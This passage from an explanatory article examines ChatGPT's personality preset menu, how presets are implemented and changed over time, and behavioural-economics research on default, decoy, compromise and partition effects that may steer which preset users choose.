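# Preset personality menus in consumer chatbots and how they steer the character users choose

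## What a personality preset is and how ChatGPT's list has changed

A personality preset is a named character or style that a company writes in advance and a user can select for a chatbot's replies. OpenAI's ChatGPT has offered a short list of presets since August 2025. Amazon's assistant Alexa+ has a set of styles, and xAI's Grok has modes. Companion apps present their options as people or creatures, each with a name, a look and often a relationship to the user.

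A menu is the full list of presets that a product shows. The default on ChatGPT's menu differs from the other entries because users get it without choosing anything. Even users who have never opened the settings are talking to a character that OpenAI wrote.

ChatGPT is the easiest case to follow because OpenAI keeps dated release notes and publishes sample replies for every preset. OpenAI's help page defines a personality as the style and tone ChatGPT uses when responding, a combination of "traits, voice, and behavior". A trait is one dimension on which characters differ, such as warmth, formality or directness. A preset is a bundle of traits that the user must take or leave as a whole. Professional, for instance, combines formal phrasing, business jargon, a clear structure and, in languages whose verbs mark politeness, the forms suited to a workplace. Users who want that structure without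 the jargon have no preset to choose.

### One question, seven answers

OpenAI shows the differences by answering the same requests under every option. One request is "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" The table lists the options on the help page as of 8 September 2026, with the descriptions shortened and the replies paraphrased.

| Option | Description | Gist of the sample reply |
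|---|---|---|
| Default | Clear and neutral | Spiralling a bit is normal, because brains fill a silence with theories |
| Professional | Polished, precise, formal | Yes, probably; paste the message and ChatGPT will check whether its wording is the real worry |
| Friendly | Warm, chatty, reflects the user's thoughts back | Probably, which is no moral failing; life may have got busy, so park the thought |
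| Candid | Direct and encouraging | Probably, and that is human; treat silence as unknown and go and do something else |
| Quirky | Playful and imaginative | The brain is spinning a tiny silence into a Greek chorus; an hour means roughly nothing |
| Efficient | Concise and plain | The user is assuming intent from silence, and the data support no conclusion |
| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry, blunt help | The brain is writing a season of plot twists; people ignore their own laundry for longer |

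All seven replies make much the same point, that an hour of silence means little, but they differ in more than vocabulary. ChatGPT answers yes or probably under Professional, Friendly and Candid, while under Efficient it comments on the quality of the evidence. It offers to look at the original message only under Professional. These are OpenAI's own samples, and some of the others on the page stop partway through (one ends on the colon before a list), so they are good evidence of how OpenAI intends each preset to sound but weak evidence of what users usually get.

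A person who likes none of the seven presets can use separate settings, such as custom instructions, where a user writes in free text how the chatbot should respond in all conversations. The worried texter could write "start with yes or no and skip the reassurance", a character that no preset quite supplies. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company raised the limit for custom instructions on its Plus, Pro and organisational plans from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on 15 July 2026.

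ChatGPT's characteristic controls are a middle option between the preset menu and the blank custom instructions box. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji separately to More, Less or Default. For example, a user could keep the default character but turn down its warmth. When the controls appeared, The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reported OpenAI's note that they probably work as an extension of custom instructions. They cover only four traits, so the preset still determines others, such as sarcasm and formality.

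ChatGPT has since added a setting that is easy to confuse with personality presets because its purpose is similar. Business Today's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now mimic your writing style from emails* describes a Writing Style option, also under Personalization, that draws on the user's emails, messages and files in connected apps to write text that sounds like the user. It is not a preset, because OpenAI didn't write the style in advance and it isn't a named option on a list. It is also available to fewer users, since it requires a paid plan, the web version and access to ChatGPT Work, the product's mode for longer tasks.

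### From the dropdown to the reply

On the web, users choose a personality from the "Base style and tone" dropdown in the Personalization section of Settings. The choice applies immediately to every chat, including those already under way. Until 7 November 2025, three months after the presets launched, a new choice affected only new conversations. The first presets also did not apply to Voice mode.

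When a user chooses a preset, OpenAI adds an instruction to the system prompt, the text that a provider places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of all the text before it, so the instruction influences every reply.

The firmest evidence for this step comes from one preset, Nerdy, which is no longer on the menu. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's post about an odd verbal habit in its models, quotes part of Nerdy's system prompt, which begins, "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." The prompt then instructs the model to show passionate enthusiasm for truth, philosophy and the scientific method, undercut pretension with playful language, and avoid self-seriousness on weighty subjects. People chose Nerdy based on its name and OpenAI's public description at launch,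 a single sentence about playfulness, curiosity and clear explanation.

Users who don't choose a preset also seem to get a hidden instruction, which OpenAI can rewrite at any time. On 22 January 2026 the company announced a more conversational default personality for its GPT-5.2 Instant model under the heading "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update".

The best guide to the other presets is OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, which was written for outside programmers. It contains four complete sample instructions, which the company compares to ChatGPT's built-in presets. Two of them, Professional and Efficient, share a name and almost all of a one-line description with entries on ChatGPT's menu. The Professional sample requires the grammar of business communication and a relationship that is "cordial but transactional", and it forbids comments on the user's spelling. The Efficient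 sample rules out opinions, emotional language, emoji, greetings and closing remarks. With that instruction, OpenAI asked its GPT-5.2 model for a grocery list for tomato soup, and the reply was only the list, with optional items marked. These are samples for developers to adapt, and the text behind ChatGPT's own Efficient preset may differ. They do show that a short instruction can be enough, since the Efficient sample is eight short paragraphs, most of them a single sentence.

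An instruction only helps if the model has learned to act on it, and OpenAI trains for this too. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI used one such rule to encourage the Nerdy character, and applied it only when Nerdy's instruction was present. A preset is therefore partly an instruction and partly trained behavior. This suggests, though OpenAI does not say so, that a user who pasted the Nerdy text into another company's chatbot would not get the effects of that training.

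Saved memories, the details that ChatGPT keeps from one conversation to the next, are the clearest example of something that can weaken or override a preset. OpenAI gives the example of a stored preference for serious and professional responses, which "may override or reduce the visible traits" of the chosen personality. A user might select Quirky, get rather sober replies, and conclude that Quirky is dull, when the cause is a remark from months ago. ChatGPT may have stored that remark without being asked, because in June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a version of memory that updates itself with whatever details ChatGPT determines to be most important. Since May 2026, users have been able to open a list of the memories, past chats and custom instructions behind a reply, but OpenAI does not name the preset among the items listed.

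A request within a conversation, such as one for a straight answer with no jokes, can also "adjust or obscure" the preset, according to OpenAI. The company is vaguer about custom instructions. It says that a personality works "alongside" them and that the instructions can add nuance, but it states no rule for when the two directly conflict. OpenAI's help page therefore offers no assurance that an instruction such as "always be gentle with me" will override the Cynical preset.

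The last exception is probably the largest in practice. When a user asks for an email draft, code, a social media post or a résumé, ChatGPT is supposed to fit the work to the request and its context and leave the personality out. In OpenAI's example, a user with Friendly selected asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs and gets plain functional code without the chattiness. Three of the four developer samples show how to instruct a model to do this, ending with a direction not to force the personality on such written work or apply it automatically.

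In OpenAI's sample replies to coding requests, the personalities differ in the line or two before the code. Asked for a simple maze game, ChatGPT under Cynical remarks that the player will eventually wonder why they didn't just go outside. Under Quirky it includes an emoji, and under Efficient it skips the introduction. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to produce documents or programs will see their chosen personality mostly in the text around the work, and has less reason to care which one it is than someone who uses ChatGPT to talk.

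OpenAI says that changing the personality does not change what ChatGPT can or cannot do or which safety rules it follows, and "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". The Decoder reports the same assurance for the characteristic controls. OpenAI's help page includes no test of this claim. The phrase "how ChatGPT communicates" is also broad enough to cover differences in content as well as tone. On the same page, OpenAI tells users to expect an occasional clarifying question from Friendly, clear warnings about risks and gaps from Candid, and occasional citations from Efficient.

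### The menu since August 2025

The first menu appeared on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-5 model. Users could stay on Default or choose one of four characters. OpenAI described Cynic as sarcastic and dry, Robot as precise and emotionless, Listener as warm and laid-back, and Nerd as playful and curious.

OpenAI released the next version of the list, which had eight options, with GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. It renamed Listener to Friendly, Robot to Efficient, Cynic to Cynical and Nerd to Nerdy, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. The table shows how each option changed across the three versions of the list.

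| August 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | Default |
| Listener | Friendly | Friendly |
| Robot | Efficient | Efficient |
| Cynic | Cynical | Cynical |
| Nerd | Nerdy | (gone) |
| | Professional | Professional |
| | Candid | Candid |
| | Quirky | Quirky |
| **5 options** | **8 options** | **7 options** |

The published descriptions suggest that the first two changes gave old characters new names. OpenAI described Listener as reflecting the user's thoughts back "with calm clarity and light wit", and uses the same words for Friendly. It describes both Robot and Efficient as giving direct answers without extra words, but dropped "emotionless" for Efficient. The descriptions don't show whether the hidden instructions behind the names stayed the same. The announcement also gave Cynical and Nerdy slightly less prominence, listing six other options as the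 updated presets and then mentioning in brackets that these two were "still available".

In the same note, OpenAI said it was experimenting with finer controls over how concise, warm and scannable replies are, and how often they use emoji. The characteristic controls, released on 19 December 2025, covered warmth, emoji, headers and lists (presumably the "scannable" part), and enthusiasm, which the note had not mentioned. They did not cover conciseness. Users who want shorter answers without otherwise changing the character therefore have to ask for them in words, because Efficient, the preset for brevity, also has a plain manner.

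On 17 March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy preset. In the release note, it said it was simplifying the options and improving the quality of responses. Six weeks later it linked the preset to its models' increasing use of the word "goblin". OpenAI moved everyone who had selected Nerdy to the default rather than to Quirky, the other preset with "playful" in its description, and pointed them to the settings if they wanted something else.

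That left seven options in September 2026, and the release notes up to 30 October 2026 record no further change to the list. The controls were still in use in October, when Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, explained five settings for how ChatGPT talks and dated them to the previous December.

However, a preset's behavior can change even when its name doesn't. OpenAI made the default warmer on 15 August 2025, eight days after launch, because users had found GPT-5 too reserved and professional, and revised it again in January 2026. The underlying models changed more often. ChatGPT's everyday model was GPT-5 when the menu first appeared, followed by GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.5, 5.6 and, by October 2026, GPT-6. Different models can follow the same instruction in noticeably different ways, so someone who chose Cynical in November 2025 and kept it has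 very likely talked to several slightly different versions of that personality.

OpenAI plans a bigger change for December 2026, when it intends to merge ChatGPT's separate Chat and Work tabs. TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* takes its title from a Reddit user in the small group of Pro subscribers who got the merged version early. The user found that it behaved "like a standard AI assistant". TechRadar's writer saw a milder contrast after asking "How are you?" in both existing tabs. The Chat reply included a smiley and a joke about Mondays, while the Work reply was one polite line. A few complaints from an early trial may not reflect the finished product, and because they concern how the replies sound, they don't show that OpenAI has changed the preset menu. They do suggest that the mode can affect the chatbot's character as much as the preset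 does.

The other ways to customize ChatGPT's personality are changing too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs, the shareable versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular purposes, and to move people to plugins, which can hold reusable instructions. Custom instructions, which now allow up to 5,000 characters, remain the most open-ended alternative to the presets.

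### Coverage and steering

In September 2025, the menu had five options, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. Any list that short will suit some users better than others. One could make two different complaints about it, and each would need different evidence.

The first is coverage, meaning how close the nearest option on the menu comes to the character each user would want. When OpenAI withdrew Nerdy, coverage got worse for anyone whose ideal was closer to Nerdy than to any of the seven remaining options, even if they knew exactly what they wanted both before and after the change.

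The second question, about steering, is whether the menu's composition, order or wording changes what users pick, beyond limiting which characters they can pick. Suppose a user who was never interested in Nerdy preferred Quirky to Friendly while Nerdy was on the list, but preferred Friendly once Nerdy was removed. Or suppose more people chose Efficient than had chosen Robot, although the instruction behind both names was the same. In either case, the menu would have changed users' choices even though the characters that mattered to them were available throughout.

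## The default character and how many users leave it

A provider can keep every character on the menu and still steer users by choosing which one they get if they do nothing. Psychologists call this the default effect. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) define it in *When and why defaults influence decisions* as the difference in choices between people who have to opt out of something and people who have to opt in. Their best-known example is organ donation, where a form can ask people to tick a box if they want to be donors or to tick it if they don't.

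An equivalent experiment on ChatGPT would start half of new users on the standard character and half on Friendly, give both groups the same menu, and count how many in each group were using Friendly a month later. No provider seems to have published such an experiment, so a default effect on chatbot personalities is mostly inferred from research on other choices, such as pensions, insurance and medical treatment.

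### Why people might stay

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep a default: keeping it takes less effort, it looks like a recommendation, and people judge the alternatives against what they already have. All three can operate at once.

Changing ChatGPT's character takes about four clicks on the web, which is easier than leaving some other defaults. Chile, for example, at one point required a notarized statement to opt out of organ donation, where ticking a box had previously been enough. Finding the best preset takes longer than switching, because the user has to try several on real questions.

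A settings page can also go unnoticed, a problem that "effort" doesn't describe very well. Someone filling in a donor form at least sees the question, but a person can use ChatGPT every day without learning that it has a personality menu. That person keeps the default without ever weighing the benefits of a better character against the four clicks needed to change it.

The second explanation, that a default implies a recommendation, fits the way OpenAI presents the options. Its help page calls Default "the standard ChatGPT style" and lists the users or tasks that every other preset is best for. A reader could reasonably conclude that Default is for everyone and the rest are for people with particular tastes. The strength of this effect probably depends on how much users trust OpenAI, since Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted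 whoever had set them. The implied recommendation also can't influence users who don't know that OpenAI picked one character out of several.

The third explanation, the default as a reference point, does not require users to have seen the menu beforehand. A user may find Efficient cold after a year with Default, but might have found Default wordy after a year with Efficient. People also tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which favors the familiar character. Jachimowicz and colleagues expected this attachment to be stronger when a default had been in place for a while and when people had little experience with that kind of choice. Both conditions probably hold for many ChatGPT users.

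Some users can react strongly to losing a familiar character. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. The objections are consistent with loss aversion, but people who simply thought GPT-4o was better would have complained too.

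### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. The average default effect, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results within the groups. In the datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the effect corresponded to a difference of about 27 percentage points.

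The results varied widely across datasets. In 46, making an option the default significantly increased how often people chose it, in ten it had no significant effect, and in two it made people less likely to choose the option. The researchers estimated that about 98% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than from chance.

To find out why, two trained coders rated how strongly each of the three explanations was likely to apply in each study. Effects were larger where the coders saw more of an implied recommendation or a stronger reference point. Effect size did not detectably vary with their ratings of effort, but few of the studies had deliberately varied how hard it was to opt out. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covers interventions that make a choice easier or harder, found that those changing the effort involved had the largest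 average effect (0.52), so the four clicks may still matter.

Defaults also had larger effects on choices about products and services than on other choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may have weaker preferences about what they buy than about, for example, the environment. If so, defaults may strongly influence which chatbot personality people use, since few people start using ChatGPT with a settled view of how sarcastic it should be.

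These averages may exaggerate the effect, because journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones. Researchers have debated this problem mostly for nudges, such as defaults, which change how options are presented without removing any. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. In the first version, defaults had an average effect of 0.62, the largest of the nine techniques compared.

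Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data with a method that averages over several statistical models of publication bias. The overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a 95% credible interval of 0.00 to 0.43. The evidence that these nudges have an average effect was almost exactly as strong as the evidence that they have none. Maier and colleagues didn't report a separate figure for defaults.

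Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also got averages close to zero, using three other corrections, but they named defaults as an exception to the warning in their title. For this exception they cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it is not independent support for a large default effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues had tested for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, but they cautioned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

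Some nudges can also have real effects even when the average is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that the corrected models still imply a wide spread, with some nudges working well and others backfiring. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. The models get an average near zero by assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. If most nudges instead have small positive effects and a few have large ones, the published estimates would look much the same even if few or no negative results had been suppressed.

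This is a good objection to the headline "no evidence for nudging", but the post's alternative figure of 0.26 is less persuasive. It is the average of only the positive part of the curve fitted by the method Maier and colleagues used, and the positive part of any bell curve has a positive average, even when the whole curve is centered on zero.

Trials that researchers could not selectively publish also help show the size of the problem. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared nudges in academic journals with the complete records of two nudge units, teams that test nudges for public bodies. The nudges increased take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the units' 126 trials.

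More people would probably end up with Friendly if OpenAI made it the default, but studies of donor forms and savings plans are not enough reason to expect an increase of 27 percentage points.

The closest evidence from chatbots concerns a menu of models rather than characters. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, had to select it themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router that chooses automatically, based partly on the request's complexity. By August 2025, after this change, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025).

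These figures suggest that most people, including most paying ChatGPT users, had not been using the model menu. They don't isolate the effect of the default, because OpenAI introduced a new model at the same time and the router selects a model separately for each request. Users may also care much less about which model they have than about whether it makes jokes.

### What Nerdy's 2.5% can and cannot show

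OpenAI has published one figure for the use of a personality preset. While investigating why its models mentioned goblins so often, it found that the Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. The menu had eight options at the time, so equal use would have given Nerdy 12.5%.

Equal use is a poor benchmark for judging whether Nerdy was unpopular, because Default's users include everyone who has never opened the settings. OpenAI didn't give Default's share, and Nerdy's 2.5% is compatible with very different figures for it, as the two invented divisions below show.

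| | If few people leave Default | If most people leave Default |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 82.5% of responses | 40% |
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The other six presets together | 15% | 57.5% |
| Nerdy's share of all non-default responses | 14% | 4% |

In the left-hand column, Nerdy is about as popular as the average alternative, since one seventh is about 14%. It looks unpopular only because hardly anyone uses any of the alternatives. In the right-hand column, users readily leave Default, but most of them avoid Nerdy. OpenAI could show which column is closer to the truth by publishing one more number, Default's share.

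The figure also counts responses rather than users. People who chose Nerdy made up about 1.3% of users if they received twice as many responses as other users on average, and almost 5% if they received half as many. It seems plausible that people who customize ChatGPT also use it more than average, which would put the share of users below 2.5%, but OpenAI has released no data to confirm this. Even 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in September 2025 would be more than seven million people.

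Users can also change the chatbot's character while staying on the Default preset, by adjusting the characteristic controls or writing custom instructions. A tally of presets may still count them as Default users, which could make users look more passive than they are.

Comparable figures for other presets or providers don't seem to be public. Some users valued GPT-4o for its conversational style and warmth, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reports that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure isn't comparable because it is not a share of the people who could have chosen GPT-4o, which OpenAI had restored only for paying subscribers. Those who did choose it may also have wanted something other than its manner.

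### A setting in a menu and a pop-up that advertises it

In December 2025, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website pointed some users to the personality menu, so they did not have to find it themselves. Arora (2025) reported that many users in India had noticed the pop-up, which was titled "Try a new personality for ChatGPT" and told them they could adjust the tone and style of replies and change the setting at any time.

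Users who see a pop-up like this learn that the setting exists, and the pop-up probably saves them some effort too. They have still spent months talking to Default, so it remains familiar. The pop-up might even reverse the implied recommendation to keep the default, since "try a new personality" is an invitation from OpenAI to leave it.

If most people were using Default because they had never heard of the alternatives, many should have switched when the pop-up appeared, but few should have if they were using it because they liked it or were used to it. Arora gives no figures for how many people switched, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any.

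Some people will try another preset just because it is new, so the share using one a month later would be a better measure of how many users leave the default than the share who tried one on the first day. If OpenAI showed the pop-up to some users before others, it could compare the two groups over the same weeks to separate the pop-up's effect from that of the new GPT-5.1 model and its longer menu.

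Inviting users to choose a character is still different from requiring them to. Jachimowicz and colleagues recommend adding a forced-choice group to studies of defaults, in which people must pick an option before they can continue, to see what they choose when nothing is preselected. A chatbot could do this by asking new users to pick a character before their first conversation. The standard style would then need its own name, and users would get it only by picking it.

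OpenAI's 2.5% figure comes from an investigation it began after launching GPT-5.4, some months after the pop-up appeared in India. Some of the people using Nerdy by then may have picked it because OpenAI had prompted them with the pop-up, so the figure doesn't measure how many users find and change a buried setting on their own.

### Staying with Default on purpose

The default effect may influence even a user who knows the alternatives and chooses Default. For example, she might read the list in the dropdown, try Efficient for an afternoon and go back to Default because she likes its fuller answers.

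However, the default effect is the difference between what people pick under one default and what they pick under another. To tell whether it applies to her, we would need to know what she would have done if OpenAI had started her on Friendly and listed today's standard style further down under a name such as Balanced. The default made no difference to her if she would have switched to Balanced, but it did if she would have tried Balanced for an afternoon and gone back to Friendly, even if she thought about it just as carefully. We can't tell which from her own explanation, because she might sincerely praise the fuller answers in one case and the warmth in the other.

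Some evidence suggests that people who take their time are harder to steer. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) combined four experiments with four pilots and found that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, however, summarizes research in which a nudge's effect depended on whether people already wanted the option it favored, not on whether they decided automatically or deliberately. Neither line of research concerns chatbot personalities, and a user who tries Efficient for an afternoon after a year with Default isn't comparing the two on equal terms, even if they think carefully about the choice.

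She may also have stayed with Default because no preset matched what she wanted and Default was the closest. In that case, her choice would have nothing to do with steering, and changing the default would still leave her without the character she wanted.

A count of presets doesn't distinguish a user who knows about the other presets and stays on Default from one who has never opened the settings. OpenAI could tell them apart if it recorded who had opened the menu or tried another preset. Those records would show that the first user didn't stay because she was unaware of the setting, but not whether she preferred Default's character or had just become used to it.

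## How the other options on a list change which one people pick

A user who stays on Default because no other preset suits her may switch when OpenAI adds a better one. This is an effect of coverage, since the menu now includes a preset that suits her, but it could be mistaken for steering because it follows a change to the menu.

### A new pick without a new preference

Suppose that only warmth and bluntness matter, and that every character has a score from 0 to 10 on each. The user's ideal chatbot is warm and very blunt, with 7 for warmth and 8 for bluntness. She picks the option on the August 2025 menu that is closest to her ideal. The straight-line distance from her ideal to an option with warmth w and bluntness b is √((w − 7)² + (b − 8)²).

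| Option (all scores invented) | Warmth | Bluntness | Distance from (7, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Listener | 8 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Cynic | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Robot | 2 | 7 | 5.1 |
| Nerd | 7 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Candid, added later | 6 | 8 | 1.0 |

She picks Nerd, which is as warm as she wants but far too gentle. When OpenAI adds Candid, she switches, and the distance between what she wants and what she gets falls from 4 to 1. Her ideal stayed at (7, 8) throughout, though someone who saw only her two picks might conclude that she had stopped liking playful characters and come to prefer plain speaking.

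Someone whose ideal is (5, 8) would have picked Cynic from the original five and also switches to Candid, while someone at (8, 2) stays with Listener. Adding Candid could halve Cynic's share and leave Listener's unchanged, so that Listener overtakes Cynic even though nobody's preferences have changed. The general idea is that a new product takes a disproportionate share from the products it resembles, which Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) call the similarity hypothesis in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. A change in the relative popularity of two presets is therefore weak evidence of steering.

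If everyone picks the nearest option, though, a new option can never make an old one more popular. A Listener user may switch to Candid when it is added, but she has no new reason to switch to Cynic.

### Regularity

Researchers who study choice call this condition regularity. If x is an option on a short menu A, and a longer menu B contains everything on A and something more, then

P(x is chosen from A) ≥ P(x is chosen from B).

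According to Huber and colleagues, most mathematical models of choice assume regularity, meaning that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one, and experiments had supported this assumption at the time they wrote. Regularity also implies that removing an option never lowers the share of one that stays. If Quirky's share had fallen when OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, that would have been weak evidence of steering, because a before-and-after comparison also reflects changes in the models and in who was using them.

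Regularity can fail even when everyone chooses sensibly. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on a menu. When the restaurant adds a more expensive one, the dish that used to be the most expensive becomes acceptable to her, and its share can rise even though her rule hasn't changed.

The other options on a chatbot's menu could have a similar effect. OpenAI recommends Candid for moments when users need someone to "just say it" while still rooting for them. A user who sees only the name might expect harshness. If the menu also lists Cynical, she can see that OpenAI put the sarcasm there and that Candid is probably the kinder of the two. The comparison would then steer her choice, quite possibly to a character she likes better.

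Regularity can hold even when a new option steers some users. Suppose 10% of users pick Candid from a menu without Cynical. When Cynical is added, 2% of all users switch to it from Candid because they wanted sarcasm all along, and 1% switch from Friendly to Candid because Cynical makes Candid look better. Candid's share falls to 9%, so regularity holds, but the users who left Friendly were steered. Huber and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no violations because the added options were good enough to take many users from the others, which hid this effect.

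### An option that is worse than its neighbor

To get around the masking, Huber and colleagues added options that almost nobody would want. In one of their examples, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, and another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Sensible people could prefer either. The researchers then add a third six-pack that costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. It is worse than the first, which has a higher rating at the same price, but it is cheaper than the second. The third beer is called the decoy, and the first is the target.

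Huber and colleagues gave choices like this to 153 business students, covering cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Across 24 comparisons between different groups of students, a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of them. In one car choice, the target's share rose from 44% to 66%. This is the attraction effect, and it violates regularity because adding an option to the list increases the target's share. The difference was smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later with the decoys removed. With a decoy present, 56% had picked the target, and 53% picked it without one. The researchers attributed this to students repeating their earlier answers.

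They offer several possible explanations. Adding a beer rated 40 widens the range of quality, which may make the gap between 50 and 70 look less important. The target is also clearly better than the added beer, and a person who doesn't want to weigh price against quality may choose it for that reason.

Cynical could act as a decoy for Candid. In the invented scores the two are equally blunt, but Candid is warmer, so a user who wants plenty of both traits will think Candid is better. Friendly (the old Listener) isn't clearly better than Cynical, because it is less blunt. The attraction effect predicts that more people will choose Candid when Cynical is on the list, mostly at Friendly's expense. The prediction fails for anyone who enjoys sarcasm. OpenAI recommends Cynical to users who want "sarcastic, entertaining replies that are still actionable", and those users would seriously consider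 choosing it over Candid.

A larger problem is that the attraction effect may depend on numbers, which ChatGPT's menu doesn't have. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies. They found the effect in four of the five studies that described the options with numbers alone, in two of the five that added pictures or words to the numbers, and in none of the 27 where people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one quality without a number. The table shows how often people picked the target in some of these studies.

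| Choice and how it was described | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions, picture quality as a number | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions, picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |
| Orange juice, quality as a number | 26% | 56% |
| Orange juice, quality as a number and in words | 14% | 26% |
| Orange juice, quality in words only | 26% | 22% |
| Restaurants, food and atmosphere in words | 47% | 49% |

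The restaurant choice most resembles a preset menu, because people read short descriptions, such as superb food with inattentive waiters and dirty tablecloths, without prices or ratings. Frederick and colleagues were repeating a 1998 experiment by Sankar Sen, who had reported that adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing the target from 38% to 61%. Sen left out the 18 people who chose the decoy. Including them, about 17 of 46 people chose the target, or 37%, which is practically the same as the 38% without the decoy.

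Some decoys may put people off the option they resemble. When Frederick and colleagues offered people cherry and grape Kool-Aid, 53% chose grape, but only 39% did when a watered-down grape drink was also available. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and a similar reversal with the television photos disappeared in a much larger repeat. The same effect could still occur with chatbots. A user who reads about Cynical's sarcasm might decide she doesn't want a blunt chatbot and pick Friendly.

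None of these studies was large enough to rule out a small effect. The words-only juice test had 110 to 150 people in each group, too few to detect a change of two or three percentage points. On a menu described in words, a nine-point gain for Candid looks unlikely, and any smaller change could be a gain or a loss.

### The option in the middle

In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described a related pattern, the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a change to the list places it between two extremes. He proposed that people who can't decide which quality matters more look for a choice they can justify, and that a middle option is easy to justify.

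The best-known example comes from an experiment Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992. People split evenly between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240. When another group could also choose a still better camera at about $470, 57% took the middle one and only 22% the cheapest. Each group had roughly a hundred people, so the middle camera's rise from 50% to 57% could be chance. The cheapest camera's fall from 50% to 22% is harder to explain. If the expensive camera had simply suited some buyers better, it should have drawn most of them from the middle camera, which it most resembles.

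The compromise effect also predicts that more people will pick Candid when Cynical is added to the list. Cautious users may avoid Candid when it is the bluntest character available, but next to Cynical it becomes the moderate choice for people who want some honesty without the sarcasm.

The two explanations make different assumptions about how users see Cynical. If users think it is about as blunt as Candid but less kind, it is a decoy. If they think it is blunter, they have to trade warmth for honesty as they move from Friendly to Candid to Cynical, and Candid is a compromise. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by writing two new characters, one exactly as blunt as Candid but colder, and another colder and much blunter, and adding only one of them to each user's menu.

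Frederick and colleagues point out that the orange juice study doesn't separate these effects. Its low-quality juice made the target better than another option, but also made it the middle option in price and quality and the middle item on the page. On OpenAI's help page, Candid is also in the middle, fourth of seven options if Default counts as the first. Removing Cynical, which comes last, would leave Candid fourth of six and no longer in the exact middle, so an experiment on the menu should also randomize the order of the options.

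The compromise effect may be weaker with chatbots than with cameras. Prices put cameras in an obvious order, but personalities have no such order. Candid looks moderate if a user compares it with Friendly and Cynical, but not if they compare it with Professional and Quirky. A chatbot's personality is also a private setting that users can easily change, so they have less need to justify their choice to themselves or anyone else.

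### One line each or one line for several

A menu's designer also decides which options get their own line and which share one. People's choices can depend on these divisions even when the same options are available, a pattern called partition dependence. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, showed this pattern in how people divide money between beneficiaries, spread experiences over time and choose from a menu of things to consume. They attributed it to people's preference for spreading what they have fairly evenly over the groups they see, so that a group split into more parts gets more in total.

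Researchers have replicated the effect, although it is often smaller than in the original experiments. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of them with 607 people online. The effect fell from a Cohen's d of 3.54 to 2.12 in one, which is still very large, and from 1.34 to 0.43 in another. Zax, Bass and colleagues tested versions of a different experiment, with candy spread over several bowls, on 300 people. They found no clear sign that the bowls mattered, though they don't dispute partition dependence in general.

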